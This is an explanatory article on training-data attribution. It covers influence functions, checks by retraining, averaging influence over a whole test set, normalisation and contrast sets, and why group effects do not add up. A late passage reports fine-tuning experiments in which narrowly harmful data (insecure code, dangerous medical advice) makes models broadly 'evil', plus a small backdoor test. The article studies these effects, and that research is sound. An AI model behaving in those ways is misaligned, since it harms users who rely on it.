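# Training-data attribution for whole tasks: how evidence for an entire test set differs from influence on single examples

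## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution is the study of how a model's training examples affect what it later does. A language model's training examples are documents, such as web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and code files. Developers gather them into a pretraining corpus and train the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Most work in the field tries to find the documents that influenced a single output, such as the answer to one question. Attribution can also be applied to a whole test set, to find the small part of the corpus that accounts for a model's ability at arithmetic or reading comprehension. Both kinds of attribution use the same few quantities.

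The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. Training computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of documents, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Retraining means running this whole process again on a changed corpus. A query is the test example, or set of test examples, whose result someone wants to trace back to the corpus.

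### Leaving documents out

Suppose a developer deletes one document $z$, retrains, and measures the query's loss again. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters trained on the full corpus, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those trained without $z$, and $f$ for the target, meaning whatever number one wants to explain:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

If $f$ is a loss, a positive value means that the model does worse without the document. The leave-group-out effect is the same difference for a set of documents $S$ removed together, $f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta)$. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines both effects together, treating a single document as a group of one. It leaves the choice of $f$ open, so $f$ can be, for example, the loss on one example or an average over a validation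 set.

Randomness in training complicates these definitions. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. Comparing one run that includes the document with one that doesn't therefore mixes the document's effect with random variation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes this randomness by defining attribution in terms of how the distribution of outcomes over training runs depends on the dataset. The paper reports that some examples change that distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean, so measuring only the average effect can miss them.

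Measuring every leave-one-out effect requires retraining the model once per document. This takes too much compute for a large language model, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

### The influence function

The standard estimate comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning. The method calculates how the trained model would respond to a very small change in a document's weight, then extrapolates to removing the document entirely.

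Take the ideal case, in which training finds the parameters with the lowest possible average loss over $N$ documents. Write $J(\theta)$ for the average loss at parameters $\theta$; each document has weight $1/N$ in it. Give one of them, $z$, whose own loss is $L(z,\theta)$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \, \bigl[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\bigr]$$

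Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ cancels the document altogether, and $\epsilon = +1/N$ amounts to putting in a second copy.

Next comes the shift in the parameters. At a minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Hence

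$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last step is the chain rule: the target changes by its own gradient times the shift in the parameters. With $\epsilon = -1/N$ this gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, is the direction in which the parameters drift when the document is removed. The inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points, rescales that drift. It makes the shift small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on other documents and large in directions that would barely change it. The inner product with $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ then picks out the part of the shift that affects the query. A document can move the parameters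 a good deal and still have no influence on a given query, if it moves them in a direction that doesn't change the query's loss.

In a toy example, the documents are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model is a single guess, and the loss on a number is half the squared distance between it and the guess. Training settles on the average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, and the gradient for the query, the number 2, is $3 - 2 = 1$. The formula predicts that removing the 6 changes the query's loss by $\frac{1}{4}\times 1\times 1\times(-3) = -0.75$. When the 6 is actually removed, the guess moves to 2 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The estimate has the right sign but is 50% too large in magnitude. An error like this is to be expected, because the formula extrapolates linearly and the 6 is a quarter of the data.

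The Hessian matters because it can change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten ones from sevens. When they computed influence without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image counted as helpful. When they included it, many of those images counted as harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

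For a network with billions of parameters, nobody can compute or invert $H$ directly, so much of the field's work goes into approximating or avoiding it. EK-FAC splits the matrix into one block per layer and builds each block from two much smaller matrices that are easy to invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used it on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network by a linear model, compresses the gradients with random projections, and applies a leave-one-out formula already known for logistic regression. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), uses gradients at saved checkpoints of the training run, instead of the Hessian, to estimate how much the query's loss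 changed whenever training used the document.

The shortcuts reduce accuracy by different amounts. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, TRAK's leave-one-out formula adds a negligible error. The linear approximation adds a large error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, though using too few random projections can make even that separation unreliable. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples.

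### What the estimate is an estimate of

The derivation assumes that training reaches a unique minimum. This is approximately true for logistic regression, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely for the 500 most influential training images. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained five networks on handwritten digits. They deleted one random training example at a time, retrained from the original starting point, and compared the actual change in test loss with the influence estimate. The rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.12, which is in effect no relation. Noise may account for part of this, because each correlation rests on only 20 deletions and a randomly chosen example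 seldom matters much. But they also traced most of the mismatch to three sources outside the linear algebra. First, retraining starts afresh, while the influence formula describes a small move away from the finished model. Second, damping, a term that practitioners add to make the Hessian invertible, penalises large moves. Third, a half-trained network keeps improving when it is retrained, regardless of the deleted example. In a small language model, this third source was the largest.

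They then defined the quantity that influence functions do track, the proximal Bregman response function. It measures how the finished model would change if one raised its loss on this document while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. For the same five networks, the rank correlations with this quantity ranged from 0.52 to 0.99. Grosse and colleagues checked their large-scale estimates against the same quantity, but explicitly left open how well it captures the training phenomena one ultimately cares about. A high influence score is therefore good evidence about how a trained model would respond to small changes around its current state. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of retraining from scratch, which needs to be tested.

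### Removal, reweighting and replacement

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing, reweighting and replacing a document are distinct counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about another. A document's high influence therefore does not establish that the model would be worse without it, or better with something else in its place. Removal compares two finished models, one trained with the document and one without. Reweighting measures how fast the target changes as the document's weight moves slightly from its present value. Replacement compares two corpora, one with the document and one with something else in its place.

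The influence function is exact only for reweighting. For replacement, Koh and Liang subtract one document's influence from the other's, so the estimate depends as much on the incoming document as on the outgoing one. In the toy corpus, where the guess starts at 3, the actions on the number 6 have the following effects.

| Action on the number 6 | New guess | Actual shift | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
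| Remove it | 2.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| Add a second copy | 3.60 | +0.60 | +0.75 |
| Replace it with a 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Replace it with a 9 | 3.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

Grosse and colleagues note that, to first order, adding a document and removing it have equal and opposite effects. In the real corpus the effects are not exactly opposite, but the difference is tiny for one document among millions. The difference between removing a document and replacing it does not shrink in this way. Swapping the 6 for a 9 pushes the guess in the opposite direction from deleting the 6. This matters in practice because a developer who deletes documents but keeps the training run the same length has to train on something else instead, so the experiment is a replacement even if it is called a removal.

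Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, and that data that did nothing early on may become useful later. The documents that most influenced a finished run are therefore not necessarily the ones to weight more heavily in the next.

### Shaping an answer and agreeing with it

"Attribution" can also mean a chatbot citing a web page to support a claim, and this second meaning causes confusion. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the two senses separate names. It calls a source corroborative if its content supports the output, and contributive if it is a training document that made a difference to the output, judged against a model trained without it.

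Worledge and colleagues use the running example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. Any reliable astronomy page corroborates this answer, whether or not the model trained on it, and would corroborate the same answer from any other model. Showing that the page contributed requires determining what the model would have done without it. Nearly all methods, including the influence function, measure a change in the loss. Worledge and colleagues propose looking for a change in meaning instead. By their test, the page contributed if a model retrained without it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answers "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in other units. A document may well change the loss without changing the answer.

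The documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influenced the model's output. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases, and other work in which plain keyword search found fact-stating text better than an influence method did. Neither result shows that influence scores are wrong. Keyword search is good at finding text that agrees with the output, but that text did not necessarily contribute to it.

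Their own experiment goes further by checking contribution through retraining. They split a corpus into documents with a certain property (a grammatical construction, or a particular fact) and documents without it. They trained one small model on the whole corpus and another on only the documents without the property, then looked for test items that only the first model got right. The documents with the property were, as a group, responsible for those correct answers. They then ranked the training data with influence methods. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always have the property. Reading the top-ranked documents is therefore a poor way to check an influence ranking, because a document that looks irrelevant may have contributed and one that states the answer may not have.

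### Checking predictions by retraining

A fairer check is whether the scores predict what happens when the training data change. Park and colleagues turned this into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one draws many equal-sized random subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. The actual result for a subset is the query's loss under that model, and the predicted result is the sum of the attribution scores of the documents in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the actual and predicted results, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the orders agree, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

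Take four documents, A to D, and let each score be the estimated change in the query's loss from having that document in the training set. (This is the removal formula with its sign reversed, so helpful documents have negative scores.) Say the scores are −0.30 for A, −0.20 for B, −0.05 for C and +0.10 for D. Train on four subsets of two documents each:

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Actual loss | Actual rank |
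|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.50 | 1 | 2.45 | 2 |
| A, C | −0.35 | 2 | 2.40 | 1 |
| B, D | −0.10 | 3 | 2.60 | 3 |
| C, D | +0.05 | 4 | 2.90 | 4 |

Two subsets are each one rank out of place, so the squared differences add up to 2, and Spearman's formula gives $1 - \frac{6\times 2}{4\times(4^2-1)} = 0.8$. The ranks may differ because A and B teach much the same thing, so adding their scores counts it twice. Or the two losses, which are 0.05 apart, might swap order with another random seed. To guard against that, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version that retrains several times on each subset and averages the results. Four subsets are also far too few in practice. Park and colleagues put the number of models needed at 100 to 500.

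The LDS

 depends only on order, so a method can score a perfect 1 while getting the size of every effect wrong. The subsets are also random, and ranking random halves of a corpus well doesn't show that a method can predict the effect of removing a few hundred documents chosen for their extreme scores. When Park and colleagues report an LDS for an entire test set, they compute it separately for each test example and average the results. This doesn't measure how well the attribution scores predict the test set's average loss.

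## Treating a whole test set as one target

The average loss over a test set depends on the training data just as the loss on one question does, so it can serve as the target $f$ directly. For a test set of $M$ questions, $q_1$ to $q_M$, this whole-task target is

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(q_m,\theta)$$

Removing a document changes the loss on each question by some amount, and the change in the average is the average of those changes. This is plain arithmetic. It holds for the true effects of retraining, whether one document goes missing or a thousand. The influence function preserves it, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Write $\bar g$ for the mean query gradient, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \nabla L(q_m,\hat\theta)$. Then

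$$\frac{1}{N}\,\bar g^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q_m,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The left side is the document's estimated influence on the whole task, and each term of the sum on the right is its estimated influence on one question. So, to first order, a document's influence on average test loss equals the average of its per-example influences. Averaging adds no error beyond that of the influence function's linear extrapolation.

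The identity saves a great deal of memory because a mean query gradient is a single vector, however many questions go into it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) ranked documents separately for each question and could not handle more than about 80 questions. A question's gradient takes as much memory as the model itself, and the study had to keep all the gradients, in compressed form, while it passed once through the documents. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae et al., 2025), a method for finding the training text that makes a model toxic, needed only one vector for a reference set of 10,000 toxic examples. But a score computed from the mean doesn't show which questions a document helped.

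### The document that never comes first

The whole-task ranking can differ a lot from the per-question rankings. The invented scores below are for four documents on a test of three questions. A positive score means the document helps, so removing it would raise the loss on that question.

| Document | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 9 | −3 | 2 |
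| C | −3 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Document D has twice the influence of any other document on the task, but it isn't the most influential for any single question. An evidence set that combines the most influential document for each question therefore contains A, B and C but leaves out D. A, B and C have less influence on the whole task because each of them harms a question that another one helps.

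In this small table, D is second on every list, so taking the top two documents per question would catch it. In a real corpus of millions of documents, one with a modest but even influence across questions might rank thousands of places down every list. A pool deep enough to include it would also include thousands of specialised documents, and pool membership alone would give no reason to prefer it to any of them. Ranking documents by their mean influence across the questions puts D first without a pool.

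The means rank single documents, but the effects of removing several documents often don't add up, so the documents with the highest means are not necessarily an evidence set. If the effects did add up, removing D and any two of the others would raise average loss the most, with a total of 8 against 6 for A, B and C.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a fifth document, E, scores 9, −9 and 0. Its mean of zero is correct for the average loss, which wouldn't change if E were deleted. But E is still relevant to the task. For example, if half the dates in a test have the day first and half have the month first, a document full of day-first dates would help on one half and hurt on the other.

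Finding which documents affect the model's behaviour on a task, whether they improve or worsen it, therefore requires a second measure, such as the mean of the absolute influences. This mean is 6 for E and 4 for each of the others. Computing it requires a separate score for each test example, but the mean query gradient gives only the average score.

Cancellation also makes the mean query gradient useful. Each question's gradient has a part shared with the other questions and a part specific to its names, numbers and phrasing. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, averaging $M$ questions shrinks them by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$, to a tenth of their size for 100 questions, while the shared part stays the same size. Averaging therefore removes most of the score of a document that matches only one question's wording, but preserves the score of a document that bears on all of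 them.

### Questions with large gradients

An average of losses gives every question the same weight, but questions that the model does badly on, including any with a wrong answer key, tend to affect the ranking more. This is because the gradient is close to zero where the model already predicts the tokens in the answer key with near certainty, and tends to be large where the model assigns them low probability.

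If question 1 in the table had a gradient ten times as large, every score in its column would be ten times as large. The means would become 29 for A, 16 for D, 2 for B and −7 for C, so A would rank first for the whole task because of one question.

Real influence scores do differ this much in scale. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the influence of a fine-tuning dataset on questions from seven benchmarks and found that scores for some tasks can exceed those for others by several orders of magnitude. Scores also differed widely between questions from the same benchmark.

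The usual remedy is to normalise, and researchers have done so in several ways that are not equivalent:

- Dividing each question's gradient by its length gives every question an equal pull. It amounts to replacing the plain average by a weighted target, $\sum_m w_m L(q_m,\theta)$, with a small weight $w_m$ for a question that has a large gradient.
- Ruis and colleagues divided each question's scores by the information content of the model's answer, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. This made answers of different lengths comparable.
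- Dai and colleagues standardised each question's scores: they subtracted the question's mean score over all training examples and divided by the standard deviation. In the example above, with question 1 inflated tenfold, this would put D back in the lead.

None of the resulting scores still estimates the change in average loss. Normalising makes sense if the test set is only a sample meant to represent an ability, since there is little reason to let a few unusual questions determine the scores. But if a developer will judge the model by its average loss, questions with large gradients account for more of the result, and normalising hides that.

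Where the normalisation happens also matters. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data (examples of requests and good responses), averages the test gradients first and then divides by the length of the average. At any one checkpoint, this divides every document's score by the same number, so it doesn't stop one test question from outweighing the others in the average. *LESS* also normalises the training gradients, for a different reason. A training example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be longer when there are fewer of them, so unnormalised scores favoured short examples, and training on the selected data produced a markedly worse model.

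Even so, normalising doesn't remove every bias of scale. Dai and colleagues used the normalised scores of LESS and still found that benchmarks with shorter answers received more influence on average. The correlation between answer length and average influence was −0.77 across six of the seven benchmarks. The seventh, a test of following instructions, didn't fit the pattern, and the correlation was very weak among individual questions, so answer length explains at most part of the difference.

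### Benchmarks that mix skills

Many benchmarks are collections of smaller tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Averaging over all its questions favours documents that help a little with every subject, and it gives more weight to subjects that happen to have large gradients. A document that helps a lot with only one subject may rank low.

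Xia and colleagues therefore gave each subtask a target of its own. They computed a mean gradient $\bar g_j$ for every subtask $j$, compared each training example with all of them, and kept the best match:

$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \;\cos\bigl(\bar g_j,\, u(z)\bigr)$$

Here $u(z)$ is the update that training on $z$ would subtract from the parameters, so a high cosine means the training step should lower the subtask's loss. The full method sums the cosines over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. Taking the maximum across subtasks selects any example that is good for at least one of them.

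This is the pooling rule again, applied to skills instead of questions. If the three questions in the table stood for three skills, and we took the maximum of the raw scores, A, B and C would score 9 each and D would come last with 4. That is defensible for Xia and colleagues, who were assembling training data and wanted some for every skill, but it would mislead someone looking for the documents behind the benchmark as a whole. Reporting each document's per-skill scores side by side is more informative than taking their maximum.

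Dai and colleagues tried several of these rules on all seven benchmarks at once. They used each rule to select 5, 10 or 15 percent of the data, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the selection, and averaged the benchmark scores.

| Selection rule | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Sum of influences over all questions | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Highest influence on any one question | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
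| The same, with standardised scores | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Highest mean influence on any one benchmark (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |

The sum, which ranks examples exactly as the mean does, did no better than the per-question maximum and did worse than random selection at the two larger budgets. With a second model, Mistral-7B, it did worse than random selection at all three budgets. Standardising the scores improved the per-question maximum's results on both models, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. These results come from choosing fine-tuning data for a mixture of abilities, so they don't refute the whole-task target for a single coherent ability. But they show that D's advantage in the four-document table may not hold in real data, where scores differ in scale and the top-ranked examples may repeat one another.

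### Subtracting a contrast set

D helps equally on all three questions, but that may be because it is a page of clear English that would help on any test. The part that the questions' gradients share includes the ability being tested, but it also includes grammar, punctuation and common words. When Coalson and colleagues used a mean gradient for toxic text, the documents with high influence were often full of punctuation and words like "the".

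Their remedy was to compute a second mean gradient on a contrast set, in their case non-toxic text, and subtract it. In the notation used here, with $\bar g_{\text{task}}$ for the task and $\bar g_{\text{contrast}}$ for the contrast set, the score becomes

$$\Delta(z) = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl(\bar g_{\text{task}} - \bar g_{\text{contrast}}\bigr)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the ordinary influence formula applied to a new target, the average loss on the task minus the average loss on the contrast set. The subtraction adds almost no computation because it happens once, before the pass through the documents. If D also had an influence of 4 on the contrast set, and A, B and C had none, the new scores would be 0 for D and 2 for each of the others.

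Whether D, a document that teaches English, should get a zero depends on the question being asked. D contributes to the score on a test of word problems, because a model that can't parse English can't solve them. Using a contrast set narrows the question to what the task needs and the contrast set doesn't. For a test of arithmetic word problems, a contrast set of random web text would leave in everything mathematical. A contrast set of word problems without arithmetic would also remove the skill of reading word problems, so the two choices could produce quite different rankings.

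Subtracting influence on the contrast set can also give a high score to a document that doesn't help the task. A document with an influence of 0 on the task and −5 on the contrast set scores 5, so it can outrank one that does help. Anyone using the difference should therefore check both influences separately before claiming that a document supports the task.

The contrast can be much tighter than a whole set of unrelated text. Sindlinger and colleagues used minimal pairs, in which a correct sentence such as "There are few cars" stands beside a near-identical wrong one, "There are all cars". For a correct sentence $s^+$ and its wrong counterpart $s^-$, they ranked documents by

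$$\Delta\mathcal I(z) = \mathcal I(z, s^+) - \mathcal I(z, s^-)$$

where $\mathcal I(z,s)$ is the influence of $z$ on the sentence $s$. Nearly all the wording is the same in both sentences and drops out, and what remains should concern the grammatical point. Averaged over a test set of such pairs, this becomes a whole-task target with a matched contrast for every question.

### When the loss moves and the accuracy doesn't

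People usually care about how many questions a model gets right, but the influence function can't use accuracy as its target. A tiny change in the parameters almost never flips an answer, so the gradient of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere. The loss can serve as a substitute, but either measure can improve without the other.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the best wrong answer 0.30. Without a certain group of training documents, the probabilities would be 0.50 and 0.40. The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69, but the model still answers correctly. On another question, the right answer has a probability of 0.46 and the best wrong answer 0.44, and removing the documents swaps the two. The loss rises by only 0.04, but the model now answers incorrectly. A document that made the model more confident on questions it already answered correctly could therefore rank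 first for the task without raising the model's score.

Something like this may have happened with MMLU in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. MMLU received the highest average influence of the seven benchmarks, and LESS chose more examples for it than for any other. A model trained on the 10 percent of the data that LESS chose scored 64.7 percent on MMLU, while a model trained on a random 10 percent scored 64.9 percent.

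Ruis and colleagues tested the substitute more directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and ranked those examples by their influence on the loss over 50 validation questions. They then deleted the top-ranked examples, fine-tuned again from the same starting model, and measured accuracy, with five runs per condition. Accuracy was 0.57 after deleting 2,000 random examples, 0.38 after deleting the 2,000 most influential, and 0.43 after deleting the top 2,000 ranked by TracIn. The differences were smaller on RACE, a multiple-choice dataset, where deleting 2,500 of 10,000 examples gave accuracies of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.79 respectively, and the results varied a good deal between runs.

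So loss-based influence can find data that matters for accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. But Ruis and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 50 questions they had used to compute the influence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the selected examples matter as much for other questions of the same kind, which a claim about a whole task would require. A developer could test this by using one half of a test set to compute the mean query gradient and the other half to measure the effect of retraining.

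Tests with fixed answer options also allow a smoother target that is closer to accuracy: the difference between the log-probabilities of the right answer and the strongest wrong one. The model is correct exactly when this difference is positive. The contrast that Sindlinger and colleagues compute for their minimal pairs is essentially the influence on this difference.

### Do the questions in a task share influential documents?

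The mean over a test set can be computed for any questions, even a random assortment, but it is informative only if some documents influence many of the questions in the same way. The main evidence on this comes from Ruis and colleagues, who studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' pretraining data. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions for each model. Some reasoning questions for both models asked for the slope of a line through two points. The others asked for the result of a two-step calculation (for the smaller model) or the solution of a linear equation (for the larger one).

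They used EK-FAC to compute the influence of every document on every answer, including the written steps. Then, for each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores. A high correlation means that documents which help or harm the answer to one question tend to have the same effect on the other.

The average correlation was 0.32 for the smaller model's slope questions, 0.06 for its factual questions, and 0.03 for the larger model's factual questions. Questions that required different kinds of mathematical reasoning mostly showed no correlation either. A mathematics benchmark may therefore have several separate sets of influential documents, which is a reason to split it before averaging.

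These correlations indicate how well a whole-task ranking would represent the individual questions. If the scores for all $M$ questions have the same spread and an average correlation of $\rho$, the mean scores typically have a correlation of about $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/M}$ with the scores for a single question. For the smaller model, this is about 0.6 for the 20 slope questions and about 0.3 for the 40 factual questions. Some of that correlation arises only because each question is included in the mean. The mean scores for the factual questions would be a good estimate of what changes their average loss, but would accurately describe hardly any of the individual questions.

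Ruis and colleagues used control questions to check whether slope questions correlate only because they look alike. The controls resembled the real questions but needed no reasoning. One, for instance, states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. Its correlation with the real slope questions averaged 0.05. The researchers also counted how many pairs of questions of the same type correlated more strongly than any pair that mixed types or included a control question.

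| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Factual | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Factual | 35B | 0 |

For linear equations, Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features explain most of the correlation. Format also affects the correlations for the slope questions. One pair with identical solution steps but different numbers correlated at 0.89. Another pair had the same answer and nearly the same steps, but one solution used fewer line breaks, and the pair correlated at 0.55. Sindlinger and colleagues object more generally that a document can score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the property of interest. They note that earlier work on pretraining data, including that of Ruis and colleagues, didn't explicitly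 check for this. The control questions partly check for it, though less thoroughly than retraining without the documents would.

A correlation over 5 million scores describes the bulk of the corpus as well as the extreme top, while an evidence set comes only from the top. The slope questions offer some more direct evidence about the top. Ruis and colleagues searched the 100 most influential documents for each question and found texts that explain or implement the calculation of a slope, including a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. In the larger model's rankings, 8 such documents appeared 51 times over 20 questions, so each was in the top 100 for about six questions on average. In the smaller model's rankings, 18 documents appeared 38 times. Like D, these real documents help with many questions of one type, but they also rank near the top for several of them, which D does not.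 Relative to the information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and their influence on reasoning questions also varied less from question to question.

Ruis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers. That seems fair for slopes and two-step arithmetic, but the evidence beyond those tasks is thin. The models already solved the tested tasks at least 80 percent of the time, the estimate left out the attention layers, and the 2.5 billion tokens were only a sample, which could have missed rare but decisive documents. The results also depended on the model. Across the 36 questions given to both models, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02, so a set of documents that matters for a task in one model may not matter in another.

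### Replacing the test loss with a direction inside the model

A test set is an indirect way of describing a behaviour. For a trait such as flattery there is no answer key, and the loss on any particular flattering reply depends on the words of that reply as much as on the flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a measurement taken inside the model. As a model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of these numbers that tracks a concept, either by training a simple classifier on them or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features. The projection of the activations $a_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ onto such a direction $v$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the text $x$. Concept Influence takes this projection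 as its target:

$$\mathcal I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \bigl(v^{\top} a_\ell(x_{\text{test}})\bigr)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A high score means that the document strongly affects how active the concept is on the test text $x_{\text{test}}$. Computing the gradient still requires the test text as input, but its exact wording no longer defines the target.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula until it no longer uses the test text. They drop the Hessian, and then the terms that describe how the parameters affect the activations. The remaining formula compares $v$ with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. They approximate this comparison by the difference between two projections onto $v$, one for the training response and one for the response the model would have written itself. The version that needs the least compute, the vector filter, scores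 a document by projecting its activations onto $v$. On 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds. The full method took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions, so using the direction does not by itself save time.

To test the rankings, they fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad in some narrow way: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Such data can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how evil the responses were. With Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20 percent of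 examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the test prompts but sometimes failed altogether on data that didn't, such as the faulty arithmetic.

The advantage was less clear on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method rated safest in OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at very small fractions of the data, though within the margin of error, and better above 10 percent. The vector filter beat both methods. A model trained on the 5 percent it rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set (both scored 67) and had an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

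The comparison leaves the mean query gradient largely untested. The ordinary influence functions in these experiments used only a handful of the model's own worst responses as queries. Averaging over hundreds of varied examples might have removed much of the dependence on wording that Concept Influence is meant to remove. All the experiments concern fine-tuning, and their targets are character traits and, in one small test, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase). None of them traces an ability, and it is much less certain that an ability such as arithmetic corresponds to a single direction. The case for using a direction is also weaker for abilities, because a test with an answer key already defines the target, and a document could shift the model's activations towards arithmetic without making its answers correct.

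## Why individual scores do not add up to the effect of a set

An influence score applies to a single document, whether the target is a test loss or a direction inside the model. Averaging one document's influence over many questions is exact. An evidence set is a group of documents, and the obvious way to score it is to add up its members' scores. This assumes that the documents' influences are additive, and the total can be badly wrong even when every individual score is correct.

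Suppose only two pages in a corpus give the year a bridge opened. A model trained on the full corpus has a loss of 1.0 on a question about the year. If a developer deletes either page and retrains, the model can still learn the year from the other, and the loss rises only to 1.1. If she deletes both, it rises to 3.0. The pages' leave-one-out effects are 0.1 each and add up to 0.2, but the leave-group-out effect of the pair is 2.0.

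Adding up individual scores can also overstate the effect of a set. Suppose one page names the bridge's designer, another says where that engineer was born, and the question asks for the birthplace of the bridge's designer. Deleting either page raises the loss from 1.0 to 2.5, because the model needs both facts to answer. Deleting both pages also raises it to 2.5, so the individual effects add up to 3.0 while the effect of the pair is only 1.5.

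| Pair of documents | Remove one | Remove the other | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact twice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Two links of a chain | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

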